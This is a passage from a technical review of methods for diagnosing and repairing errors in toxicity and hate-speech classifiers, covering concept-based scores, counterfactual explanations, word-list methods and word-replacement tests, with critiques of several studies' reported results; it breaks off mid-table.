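This measure has a simple interpretation. A text with a probability of 0.8 is above 80% of the possible thresholds. If the text is abusive, the classifier gets it right at those thresholds, and if it is harmless, the classifier gets it right only at the other 20%. With equal numbers of abusive and harmless texts, the formula therefore becomes:

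False sufficiency = 0.5 − (average probability for abusive texts − average probability for harmless texts) / 2

If the averages are 0.9 and 0.7, false sufficiency is 0.4. If they are equal, it is 0.5.

The researchers applied the measure to three public RoBERTa classifiers. Civil learned from Civil Comments, Jigsaw from Wikipedia comments as well as Civil Comments, and TweetEval from about 12,000 tweets with labels for offensive language. The challenge set came from HateCheck and consisted of harsh descriptions of protected groups and sentences condemning such descriptions. For the magnitude score, the researchers used sentences that describe the same groups with words for disgust or anger:

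| Classifier | False sufficiency | Implied gap between average probabilities | Magnitude score | Magnitude score, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

TweetEval gave the hateful sentences and the condemnations almost the same average probability, and also had the highest magnitude score. Nejadgholi and colleagues take this as evidence that the magnitude score can replace a challenge set, which takes work to write. But with three classifiers, two unrelated measures would rank the same one worst a third of the time by chance. The difference between Civil and Jigsaw is too small on either measure to tell them apart.

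The false sufficiency measure also can't distinguish a classifier that misses all the abuse from one that flags harmless sentences. A classifier that gave every sentence a probability of 0.01 would score 0.5, the same as one that gave every sentence 0.99. The researchers could rule out the first case for the HateCheck sentences because all three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds.

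A classifier whose outputs stay close to 0.5 can also get a poor score. If it gave every hateful sentence 0.55 and every harmless one 0.45, a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly, but the classifier's false sufficiency would be 0.45.

### Testing the agreement on single emotions

Nejadgholi and colleagues repeated the comparison for disgust, anger, sadness and fear. For each emotion, they wrote five abusive and five harmless templates and filled them with the names of eight groups, such as doctors, Canadians and football players. For the magnitude scores, they used sentences such as "They are scary".

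| Classifier and measure | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil, false sufficiency | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Jigsaw, false sufficiency | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| TweetEval, false sufficiency | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Civil, magnitude score | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Jigsaw, magnitude score | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval, magnitude score | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

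Both measures rank TweetEval as the worst classifier for every emotion, but they agree on little else, although the researchers conclude that the two are again consistent. For anger, Civil and TweetEval have almost the same false sufficiency, while TweetEval's magnitude score is more than eight times Civil's. For all four emotions, Civil has a higher false sufficiency than Jigsaw but a lower magnitude score.

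The measures also rank the emotions differently. Disgust has the highest magnitude score for every classifier, but for Civil and Jigsaw it has the lowest false sufficiency. An analyst relying on the magnitude scores would look for Jigsaw's false positives among comments expressing disgust, although the challenge set suggests that Jigsaw makes the fewest there.

The challenge sentences may explain part of the disagreement. The abusive and harmless examples use different emotion words, such as "trash" in an abusive sentence about disgust and "vindictive" in a harmless one. A classifier can tell the two sentences apart by the emotion word alone, and would then get a low false sufficiency for disgust.

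For anger, Civil may have given low probabilities to both the abusive and the harmless sentences. That would produce a high false sufficiency and a low magnitude score, but the problem would be missed abuse, not over-reliance on anger. The average probabilities for the two groups would show whether this happened.

Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend the scores only for comparing classifiers. They note that the method requires a concept that the analyst already knows to be important for the label and likely to be over-represented in the training data, and that a good result for one concept doesn't show that a classifier is free of other flaws. They also call their challenge sets simple and recommend building new ones from real posts.

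### How sentiment counts for different groups

*Towards Procedural Fairness* examines the same Civil classifier, which its developers trained to predict several kinds of toxicity and to reduce bias against groups mentioned in comments. With sentences such as "They are terrible", the classifier's direction score for the "toxicity" label was 0.87 for very negative words, 0.47 for negative words and 0 for neutral and positive words.

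The 2023 study reached a different conclusion about this classifier. It used the same sentence template with words for negative emotions and found no significant direction score. The two studies used different word lists and also computed the CAVs differently, as averages in *Towards Procedural Fairness* and from linear separators in the 2023 study.

A direct test suggests that the classifier does respond to negative words. Adding the very negative sentences to random tweets raised the probability of "toxicity" by 0.22 on average, while adding neutral sentences raised it by only 0.01.

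The researchers then replaced "They" with the names of groups. The direction scores for "toxicity" were:

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative words | Neutral words | Very positive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
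| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For "These people", the classifier responds to sentiment as expected. For Black people and gay people, even very positive words don't remove the response, which suggests that the name of the group outweighs the sentiment. This could cause false positives on comments such as "Black people are wonderful". The weak response for disabled people suggests that the classifier may miss abuse aimed at them.

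The direction scores don't measure how often either error happens, because they count only the sign of each response. The researchers could measure the size of the responses by adding the sentences about groups to random tweets, as they did with the "They are" sentences.

The study also shows how averaging can hide a strong response. The researchers combined the very negative and very positive sentences into one concept. Adding these sentences to tweets raised the probability of "toxicity" by 0.11, almost as much as the 0.12 for negative sentences, but the mixed concept's direction score was only 0.01. They consider this an advantage because the score picks out coherent concepts. But it also means that a badly chosen set of examples can make an influential concept look irrelevant to an analyst looking for the cause of an error.

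### Conceptual counterfactuals

The scores so far describe a classifier's behaviour over many texts. A conceptual counterfactual starts from one misclassified input and looks for a change in its concepts that would correct the prediction. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, developed the method for images. It has four steps:

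1. Train a linear separator for each concept in a large collection, and discard those with less than 70% accuracy on new examples.
2. Scale each CAV so that one unit equals the largest amount of the concept in the examples.
3. Search for a combination of concept changes that makes the classifier predict the correct label. A penalty on the size of the changes favours combinations of only a few concepts.
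4. Keep each change realistic. The search can't add a concept that is already present, remove one that is absent, or go beyond the amounts in the examples.

If r is the representation of the input, cᵢ the scaled CAVs and wᵢ the amount of each change, the search minimises

loss(correct label, h(r + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)) + α(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) + β‖w‖

The first term measures how far the prediction is from the correct label, and α and β set the strength of the penalties. A positive w means adding the concept would help correct the prediction, and a negative w means removing it would.

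Suppose a detector flags the harmless comment "Stop calling her an idiot" with a logit of 1.5. Adding one unit of "condemnation of abuse" would lower the logit by 2.5, and removing one unit of "insult" would lower it by 3. The search could therefore bring the logit to 0 by adding 0.6 units of condemnation or removing 0.5 units of insult. The penalty slightly favours removing the insult, the smaller change. But the comment does quote an insult, and the more useful explanation is that the detector didn't detect the objection to it. A counterfactual shows one way to correct an error, but that correction may not identify the cause.

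To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 image classifiers with known flaws. For example, one classifier had seen dogs only in snow, so it often failed to recognise dogs elsewhere. They then applied several methods to 50 misclassified pictures for each classifier and checked whether the known cause was among the top three concepts:

| Method | Known cause in the top three |
|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% |
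| Changing one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| Random choice | 2% |
| Conceptual sensitivity | 0.3% |

Conceptual sensitivity did no better than chance. Abid and colleagues point out that its developers didn't intend it for single inputs. Changing one concept at a time also relies on CAVs but worked well, which suggests that the size of the change matters. Sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny step, while the other method adds as much of a concept as the examples contain.

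These results don't show that the method can distinguish between errors with different causes. All 50 errors in each test had the same known cause, so a method that named "snow" for every picture would have scored perfectly. A test on medical images has the same limitation. A classifier trained on frontal chest X-rays misclassified 150 images taken from the side, and the method correctly identified the side view as the main problem in all of them.

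Another experiment comes closer to explaining single errors. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of dogs with either water or a bed. When they changed one concept at a time, both concepts came up as explanations for every error, even when the picture already contained one of them. The limits in step 4 lowered the score of the concept already present, but the evidence is only selected examples.

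These limits would matter especially if the method used the representation just before a toxicity detector's linear output layer, where the detector is equally sensitive to a given concept for every comment. Explanations for two false positives with the same logit could then differ only because the comments contained different concepts.

### Counterfactuals for misclassified texts

Abid and colleagues ran tests only on images and mention text as a future application. The closest test on text is in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, which changes one concept the analyst has chosen instead of searching through many. The method removes the part of a representation from which a linear model could predict the concept, such as a person's gender. It then uses linear regression to fill in what that part would typically be for the other gender.

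The researchers applied this to a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. Of the male interior designers it identified correctly after the change of gender, it had originally labelled 38% as architects. Of the female surgeons it identified correctly after the change, it had originally labelled 11% as physicians. Changing the gender in the representation was enough to correct each of these errors, which a class-wide score can't show.

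The evidence is weaker for texts in general. On the restaurant reviews of the CEBaB benchmark, the method estimated average effects well but often got the effect on a single review wrong. Its error in predicting the direction of individual effects was 0.87, against 1.00 for random guesses and 0.83 for a method that finds a similar real review. An analyst should therefore check a correction by editing the text itself.

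Other methods could bring the search closer to real texts. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) describes a method in which a large pretrained model writes a text from a list of concepts to include and exclude. An analyst could use this to produce versions of a misclassified comment with different combinations of concepts. The removal tests in *Gated Concept Adapters* also change the concepts in individual misclassified texts, but they don't search for the smallest change that corrects the label.

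### What a class-wide score can say about one error

Analysts can average a concept's effects on individual texts over a whole dataset, as the survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) describes, but they can't recover the effect on a single text from that average. The Wikipedia classifier had a direction score of 0.00 for implicit abuse, but it found 21% of the hostile tweets in East-Asian Prejudice. If only 8% of the hostile tweets were explicit, as in the labelled sample, more than half of those it found must have been implicit. The same score therefore applies both to implicit tweets that the classifier caught and to those it missed.

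A low class-wide score doesn't rule out a concept either. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, sentiment had a direction score of 0 for the "identity attack" label in sentences beginning "They are", but in sentences beginning "Women are", the score was 1.00 for very negative words and 0 for very positive ones. An analyst who tested only the "They are" sentences would wrongly dismiss sentiment as a possible cause of an error in a comment about women.

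Error rates are more informative than direction scores here, because they show roughly how many errors a concept accounts for. Suppose developers run a detector on 1,000 harmless comments:

| Harmless comments | Number | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With negative emotion | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Without negative emotion | 800 | 16 | 2% |

If the two groups are otherwise similar, the detector would have flagged about four of the 200 emotional comments even without the negative emotion. Negative emotion then accounts for about 26 of the 30 errors, so it is a good first guess at the cause of any one error. To find out which 26 it caused, the developers have to replace the emotional words in each comment and run the detector again.

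## Finding the words behind a toxicity detector's errors

Replacing words and running the detector again is slow, so developers need some idea of which words to try. To find them, Garg and colleagues ask a language model which words caused each of a detector's mistakes and sort those words into lists called Targeted Lexicon Sets. They then use concept gradients (CG) to measure which concepts the detector responds to in comments that contain those words.

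### From 232 errors to five word lists

The target model is their RoBERTa detector, trained on a balanced sample of Civil Comments. The concepts are the five toxicity subtypes. The procedure has six steps:

1. Calculate the CG of each concept for each of the 10,000 test comments, treating the concepts separately.
2. Average the scores over groups of comments, such as harmless comments that the detector flagged.
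3. Give a language model each of the 232 misclassified comments with the detector's wrong prediction, and ask for the "individual words responsible for the misclassification".
4. Remove duplicates and stop words, which are very common words such as "the". The researchers extracted 786 different words in this way.
5. Ask the language model to group the words by similarity and toxicity. It formed eight groups, and the researchers kept the five they considered most relevant as Targeted Lexicon Sets.
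6. Calculate a Word-Concept Alignment (WCA) score for each set and concept.

If CG(x) is the concept gradient for comment x, the formulas for the two averages are:

MeanCG = (sum of |CG(x)| over the comments in a group) / (number of comments in the group)

WCA = (sum of |CG(x)| over the comments that contain a word from the set) / (number of those comments)

WCA is therefore the same average as MeanCG, taken over comments that share some vocabulary. Garg and colleagues interpret a high WCA score as a sign that the words lead to errors through over-attribution, which means that the detector relies disproportionately on a concept. They report these results:

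| Set | Comments with its words | Concept linked to the words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 923 | Insult | Insult stands out, but the concepts have similar scores |
| 2 | 1,346 | Threat | Insult and obscene highest, threat third |
| 3 | 794 | Identity attack | Insult and obscene highest, identity attack third |
| 4 | 2,028 | Obscene and insult | Insult highest |
| 5 | 397 | Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit fourth of five |

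The researchers conclude that the detector relies too heavily on concepts such as "obscene" and "insult". They suggest that "insult" can outrank "threat" in comments with threatening words because those comments often also contain insults. One example describes a break-in as a threat to a family and also calls someone an idiot.

### Concept scores for correct and wrong decisions

The researchers compare wrong decisions with correct ones to see whether the detector attributes more to some concepts when it makes a mistake. They also calculate the sensitivity to an ordinary concept activation vector (CAV) as a baseline:

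| Method and concept | Harmless, passed | Harmless, flagged | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG, obscene | −0.143 | −0.030 | 0.046 | 0.059 |
| CG, threat | −0.092 | −0.024 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| CG, sexually explicit | −0.109 | −0.021 | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| CG, insult | −0.116 | −0.038 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| CG, identity attack | −0.066 | −0.010 | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| CAV, obscene | −0.073 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.065 |
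| CAV, threat | −0.061 | −0.014 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| CAV, sexually explicit | −0.128 | 0.048 | 0.111 | 0.133 |
| CAV, insult | −0.068 | −0.011 | 0.079 | 0.064 |
| CAV, identity attack | −0.057 | −0.005 | 0.024 | 0.051 |

Garg and colleagues take the negative scores for harmless comments to mean that making one more insulting or obscene would move the detector away from "non-toxic". They take the positive scores for toxic comments to mean that these concepts support the label "toxic". This reading only works if each score measures a concept's effect on the output for the comment's correct label. If all the scores measured effects on the "toxic" output, the negative values would mean that adding obscenity to a harmless comment makes it look less toxic to the detector.

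On the first reading, the scores for wrongly flagged comments do not show over-attribution. All five CG scores are three to seven times smaller in magnitude than those for harmless comments the detector passed. For "obscene", the score is −0.030 compared with −0.143, so a small increase in obscenity affects the detector less in wrongly flagged comments.

This doesn't rule out over-attribution either, because the detector's response may already have levelled off in a comment it classifies as toxic. Removing the obscenity altogether could still reverse the classification.

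The CG scores for "obscene" and "threat" are higher for missed toxic comments than for correctly flagged ones, while the scores for the other three concepts are lower. A detector that relies too much on obscenity could well miss toxic comments that contain none. To test this explanation, an analyst would need to check whether the concept model gives the missed comments low scores for "obscene", because the gradient alone doesn't show how much of a concept a comment contains.

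The choice of output might also account for the positive CAV scores for "obscene" and "sexually explicit" in wrongly flagged comments. If those scores explained the "toxic" output, over-attribution would predict positive values, because more obscenity would push a harmless comment towards "toxic".

The table also doesn't match the formula for MeanCG. The formula averages absolute values, so it can't produce the negative numbers in the table. The table most likely contains ordinary averages, in which positive and negative scores cancel out. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged comments had a CG of 0.10 for "obscene" and the other half −0.16. The ordinary average would be −0.03, as in the table, but the average absolute value would be 0.13. The detector would then be almost as sensitive to obscenity in these comments as in the ones it passed, where the average absolute value is at least 0.143.

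The averages for wrongly flagged comments are based on only 71 comments, and the table does not report how much the individual scores vary. Each comment's signed score would show whether the averages are small because the responses are weak or because strong positive and negative responses cancel out.

### Are the concept names right?

The published test results for the concept model suggest that some of the concept names are mixed up. For each concept, Garg and colleagues list how many test comments the model classified correctly and incorrectly, which also shows how many test comments contain the concept. Half the comments are toxic in both the training and the test set, so each concept should be about equally common in both. None of the five is, but every share in the test set closely matches the training share of a different concept:

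| Name in the test results | Share of test comments | Training share under this name | Concept with a matching training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 49.3% | 33.3% | Insult (49.3%) |
| Insult | 33.3% | 49.3% | Obscene (33.3%) |
| Sexually explicit | 29.0% | 11.4% | Identity attack (29.0%) |
| Identity attack | 14.9% | 29.0% | Threat (15.3%) |
| Threat | 11.5% | 15.3% | Sexually explicit (11.4%) |

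Chance can't explain a difference of 16 percentage points. If a concept's true share is 33.3%, its measured share in a random sample of 10,000 comments would typically vary by about half a point. The five test results are in alphabetical order, so someone may have attached an alphabetical list of names to outputs stored in a different order.

A separate table of precision and recall seems to list the labels in yet another order. It gives "sexually explicit" a recall of 98%, and the only similar figure in the test results is the 99% labelled "obscene". Judging by the training shares, both figures belong to insults. The recall of 82% for "insult" likewise fits the test results that seem to belong to identity attacks. The concept model therefore probably found about half of the threats and sexually explicit comments, but most of the identity attacks. This changes which CG scores deserve the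 least confidence.

The finding that "insult" dominates depends on which names the CG and WCA scores use:

- If their names are correct, the finding stands.
- If they use the names from the test results, "insult" means obscenity and "obscene" means insult, so the two leading concepts change places.
- If they use the names from the precision table, "insult" means identity attack. The detector would then seem to rely most on attacks against groups, which calls for quite different training examples.

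The researchers also print comments with high CG scores for each concept. Several of those under "sexually explicit" mention gay people without describing anything sexual, such as "Seems a bit early for a gay pride parade?" Those under "identity attack" include "We used to hang horse thieves." The names from the test results, "identity" and "threat" respectively, would fit these two comments better. But a high CG score means the detector is sensitive to a concept in a comment, not that the comment contains it, so the examples can't show which names are right.

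Checking the order of the concept model's outputs in the code would settle it. An analyst without access to the code could instead give the model a few dozen plain threats without insults and as many plain insults without threats, and see which output rises for each group.

### A language model's guess at the cause

The language model that names the suspect words receives only the comment and the wrong prediction. It has no access to the detector's gradients, representations or probabilities, and it doesn't test how changing a word affects the prediction. Its answer is a guess about what might mislead a detector, based on what the model learned about language.

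Such guesses can sound right but be wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) distinguishes faithful explanations from those that people merely find plausible. Even when language models explain their own answers, their explanations are often unfaithful. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compared the concepts that language models cited with the concepts that changed their answers when edited. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of that bias. Garg and colleagues have the language model explain a different system, about which it has even less information.

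The prompt also has no option to answer that no individual word caused the error. An error may instead come from missing context, a borderline label or a combination of several harmless words.

The problem is worse for missed abuse, which accounts for 161 of the 232 errors. Suppose the detector misses a toxic comment containing the word "idiot", and the language model lists that word as a cause of the error. "Idiot" probably pushed the detector towards the correct label, but not far enough, so listing it as a cause would be wrong. Words that make the comment look friendly, such as "please", would be more likely causes. Separate lists for missed abuse and false alarms would avoid mixing words that push the detector in opposite directions.

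Some words appear in many errors only because they appear in many comments. Hedderich and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about pictures. The word "ducks" is equally common in the questions the system gets wrong and those it gets right, but "how many" occurs mainly in those it gets wrong, which suggests that it has trouble counting. Their program, PREMISE, searches for the smallest set of word patterns that separates the two groups, and it can treat variants such as "color" and "colour" as one item. Run on the toxicity errors, it would discard any word that was equally common in correct decisions. The remaining words would still only be correlated with the errors, since a word may occur alongside the real cause.

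### What a WCA score averages

WCA has a similar weakness because it covers every comment that contains a word from the set, whether the detector classified it correctly or not. Suppose a set's words appear in 1,000 comments. The average size of the CG for "insult" is 0.12 in the 950 that the detector gets right and 0.03 in the 50 that it gets wrong. The WCA is (950 × 0.12 + 50 × 0.03)/1000 = 0.116. Nearly all of this value comes from correct decisions, so it doesn't show that the detector is less sensitive to insults in the comments it gets wrong.

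The real scores may not include any of the 232 errors under study, which come from the test set. Garg and colleagues describe the 923 comments for Set 1 as training samples. Even if all five counts came from the test set, errors could make up at most a quarter of the comments for Set 1 and 11% of those for Set 4.

They also take the 923 comments as a sign that the detector was trained heavily on these words, which may have contributed to its failures. But those comments make up only 2.6% of the training data. How many of them are toxic matters more, because training does little to teach the detector to use a word's context when the word occurs almost only in toxic comments.

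"Insult" and "obscene" also have the largest CG scores, on average, when the detector classifies comments correctly. Averaging the sizes of the scores for correctly classified harmless and toxic comments in the earlier table gives 0.104 for "insult", 0.094 for "obscene", 0.082 for "sexually explicit", 0.061 for "threat" and 0.056 for "identity attack". This may be why "insult" and "obscene" also rank highest in the sets about threats and identity attacks. The ranking may reflect the detector and the concept model in general and have little to do with the words on the lists.

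The calculation uses the words only to select comments. The CG describes the whole comment, so if "idiot" appears beside a threat, the threat affects the score for any set that includes "idiot". Absolute values also remove the direction of the influence, so a concept that pushes comments towards "toxic" can have the same WCA as one that pushes them away, although only the first could explain a wrongly flagged comment.

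A fairer version would keep the signs and calculate four averages, for wrong and correct decisions with and without the words. If the influence of "insult" were greater in errors than in correct decisions only when the words were present, there would be stronger reason to suspect the words. This would need no model runs beyond those for the CG scores, but it would still compare different comments, so it wouldn't test what the words do.

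### The same method on HateXplain

Garg and colleagues repeated the analysis on HateXplain, a dataset of posts in which annotators also marked the reasons for their labels. They trained a detector to distinguish hateful posts from normal ones and used race, religion and gender as concepts. The average CG scores were:

| Concept | Normal, passed | Normal, flagged | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed |
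|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.191 | 0.205 | 0.056 | 0.013 |
| Religion | −0.078 | −0.046 | 0.208 | 0.277 |
| Gender | −0.030 | −0.008 | 0.004 | 0.021 |

They conclude that race is an essential feature for recognising hate, that the detector gives religion too much weight in some cases, and that it relies little on gender. As evidence on religion, they cite the negative score for wrongly flagged posts. But the score for correctly passed posts is also negative, and larger in magnitude, so a negative score isn't specific to the errors.

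The scores for race are harder to reconcile with the explanation of the toxicity results. They are positive for normal posts, which under that explanation would mean that more content about race makes a post look more normal. They are also almost the same for passed and flagged posts, at 0.191 and 0.205, so they don't help explain why the detector flagged some posts and passed others.

The three Targeted Lexicon Sets for this dataset match 1, 43 and 460 sentences, so the WCA score for the smallest set describes a single sentence. An average over 43 sentences is also likely to depend heavily on a few posts.

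### Comparing texts that differ in one word

Older methods start from the comparison that WCA lacks. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, look for pairs of sentences in which different words appear in nearly the same context. They represent the five words on either side of a suspect word with BERT, find the most similar context without that word, and calculate:

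Effect of a word = average of (label of the sentence − label of its closest match)

Labels are 1 for positive or toxic and −1 otherwise. In film reviews, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" comes from a negative one, so their labels differ by 2. Replacing "spielberg" with "kevin" in a sentence about directing doesn't change the label, so the director's name is probably a spurious sign of a good review.

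Many words have no close match, so the researchers trained a small classifier to use both the effect and measures of match quality, with words that people had marked as spurious or genuine as training data. The classifier ranked a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one 82% of the time for toxic Wikipedia comments and 69% of the time for tweets. In the Wikipedia comments, it correctly treated "idiot" and "stupid" as genuine but wrongly listed "parasites" as spurious.

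The effect is computed from human labels, so it shows whether a word ought to matter, not whether a particular detector relies on it. Computing it from the detector's logits instead would measure how the detector responds to the word. Comparing the two could reveal words that the detector weighs more heavily than people do.

The necessity and sufficiency scores of Balkır and colleagues measure a detector's response directly. They reveal bias against mentions of Muslims and also predict another kind of false positive. A detector that can call a sentence hateful or abusive without any mention of a protected group may also flag harsh words about objects. Of three abuse classifiers, the one trained on the Founta tweets had the lowest necessity scores, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and flagged 37% of sentences expressing dislike of objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower".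 The other two had scores of 0.82 or 0.83 and flagged 14% and 0% of these sentences. A third method, LIME, missed a clear bias when it gave "Muslims" an average importance of almost zero in a classifier that flagged 78% of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims.

Balkır and colleagues replace words because deleting them often leaves ungrammatical sentences, and a detector may respond to the bad grammar instead of the missing word. But some of their replacements change too much. One turned a sentence calling a group the dumbest people into one denying that Americans are the dumbest people, which changes the group and adds a negation.

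Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoid this problem by changing only the name of the group. They gave four language models 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in turn with the names of seven groups. They then calculated each group's excess error rate, which is its error rate minus the average rate for the other six groups in the same templates.

All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but one missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another had a gap of 4.4 points. Most of the apparent differences in false positives disappeared in this comparison because they came from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. An analyst who compared the raw error rates would have blamed the group names for errors caused by the slurs. WCA can lead to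 the same mistake because it compares comments that differ in many ways.

### Letting a language model propose words and testing them

A language model's guesses can still be useful as a list of suspects. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use one to propose cues such as "frequent use of 'you'", but treat none as a cause until it has passed several tests:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and writes each cue as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
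2. A statistical test checks whether the cue occurs more often with one label, and a repeat on separate data guards against chance findings.
3. The researchers take texts in which the cue is present but the correct label is the opposite one. They check whether the classifier predicts the label associated with the cue more often than it does when the cue is absent.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue while keeping the label. The program confirms that the cue is gone, another language model checks the meaning, and the researchers measure the change in the classifier's probability.

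On Civil Comments, this reduced 1,695 proposed cues to ten, all of which affected both BERT and RoBERTa. Removing some of them lowered the average probability of "toxic" by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Cue | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 | 47.6 |
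| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

The effect of each individual cue is probably smaller than these figures, which the researchers describe as upper limits because GPT-4o removed all the cues in a comment together. In a stricter test that removed one cue and kept the others, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT. A large drop for derogatory terms may also be partly justified, since a word like "idiot" is often part of what makes a comment toxic.

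As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews. Words of praise and criticism were strongly associated with the labels, but none of the 13 cues they could test had a significant effect on BERT. They see this as evidence that the last step filters out correlations the classifier doesn't use. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so "superb" could only be replaced with other praise, and a classifier that relied on praise in general would barely respond. The test can therefore find no effect for a particular word even when the concept behind it drives the prediction.

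A separate study, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), supports the result for "you". It compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million Civil Comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups, respectively.

Yue then tested the effect of "you" by editing comments. Haiku flagged the recommendation "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they". It also flagged replies more often the deeper they were in a thread, although the human labels show toxicity falling slightly with depth. Deeper replies address someone more often, and rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false rise. The samples included both toxic and clearly non-toxic comments, so Yue could compare the pronoun's effect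 in both.

Garg and colleagues' procedure would almost certainly miss this cause. A language model is unlikely to name "you" when asked for the words behind a toxicity error. Even if it did, step 4 would delete "you" because standard lists of stop words include it.

### A stronger test of a suspect word

These methods can be combined into a direct test of the words on a Targeted Lexicon Set. For wrongly flagged comments, it would work as follows:

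1. For each wrongly flagged comment that contains the suspect word, find a harmless comment that also contains it but that the detector passed. The two should be similar in topic, length and number of other harsh words.
2. Replace the suspect word in both comments with a neutral word that fits the sentence.
3. As a control, replace a different word of the same type in the wrongly flagged comment.
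4. Ask people to confirm that every edited comment is natural and still harmless.
5. Record the "toxic" logit, the label and the concept model's scores before and after each edit.

The following figures are invented to show how the results might look for 40 pairs of comments that contain "damn". The last row uses 40 other errors that contain "government", a word that the language model might also have named:

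| Edit (invented data) | Average change in the "toxic" logit | Errors corrected | Average change in the "obscene" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Damn" replaced in flagged comments | −2.1 | 27 of 40 | −0.55 |
| Control word replaced in the same comments | −0.2 | 3 of 40 | −0.02 |
| "Damn" replaced in matched comments that passed | −0.7 | – | −0.52 |
| "Damn" replaced with "bloody" in flagged comments | −0.3 | 4 of 40 | −0.05 |
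| "Government" replaced in flagged comments | −0.1 | 2 of 40 | 0.00 |

Replacing "damn" corrects 27 errors, compared with three for the control word, so "damn" matters in most of these comments. "Government" appears in many errors but causes few of them.

The matched comments show whether the detector relies on the word disproportionately in its errors. Replacing "damn" lowers the "obscene" score by about the same amount in both groups, but the logit falls three times as far in the flagged comments. The detector therefore gives the same obscenity more weight in the comments it gets wrong. If the logit had fallen by 2.1 in both groups, "damn" would have the same weight in both, and the analyst would have to look for what else pushed the flagged comments over the threshold.

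Replacing "damn" with "bloody", another mild swear word, hardly changes the prediction, so the detector seems to respond to swearing in general. If "bloody" had corrected as many errors as a neutral word did, the problem would lie with "damn" itself, and the concept "obscene" would be the wrong explanation.

For toxic comments that the detector missed, the analyst would replace words that might make the comment look harmless. The edited comment would still have to be toxic.

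Testing every suspect word this way requires many more false positives than the 71 in the original test set. Running the detector on 200,000 more comments from Civil Comments, about 8% of them toxic, should produce about 2,600 at its published error rate. Testing 786 words also requires correcting the significance level, but a result as clear as the one for "damn" would remain significant. If 25 comments changed label only when "damn" was replaced and one only when the control word was, a split this lopsided would have about a one in 2.5 million probability of occurring by chance.

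## Repairing the classifier and testing the repair

Replacing a word shows how a detector responds to particular comments. Repairing the detector is a broader test, because if the diagnosis is correct, we can predict which errors the repair will remove. If a detector flags harmless comments because it relies too heavily on swearing, reducing that reliance should correct false positives that contain swearing, without affecting other errors or making the detector miss abuse that contains swearing.

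Researchers have tried four kinds of repair, each with its own prediction and its own risk:

| Repair | Errors that should become rarer | Errors that could become more common |
|---|---|---|
| Add implicitly abusive texts | Missed implicit abuse | Harmless texts flagged |
| Add toxic texts without the suspect words | Missed abuse that lacks those words | Harmless texts without those words flagged |
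| Add harmless texts with the suspect words | Harmless texts with those words flagged | Missed abuse that contains those words |
| Weaken or remove a concept inside the model | Harmless texts with that concept flagged | Missed abuse that contains that concept |

### Choosing texts by their degree of explicitness

After their 2022 diagnosis, Nejadgholi and colleagues looked for implicitly abusive tweets to add to the training data. To find them in a large collection, they gave each tweet a score called the degree of explicitness:

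1. Average the representations of the tweet and two randomly chosen examples of explicit abuse to get a CAV.
2. Calculate the direction score, the share of 2,000 random tweets with a positive sensitivity to this CAV.
3. Repeat with other pairs of explicit examples and average the direction scores.

For the Wikipedia-trained detector, CAVs made only from explicit examples score close to 1. Adding another explicit tweet keeps the score there, but adding a less explicit one changes the CAV's direction and lowers the score.

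Suppose the detector's classification head is linear, so every input has the same gradient. The sensitivity to a CAV is then the average of three numbers, one for each text in it. If four pairs of explicit examples contribute totals of 3, 5, 2 and 6, three new tweets might score as follows:

| New tweet | Its contribution | Totals with the four pairs | Degree of explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
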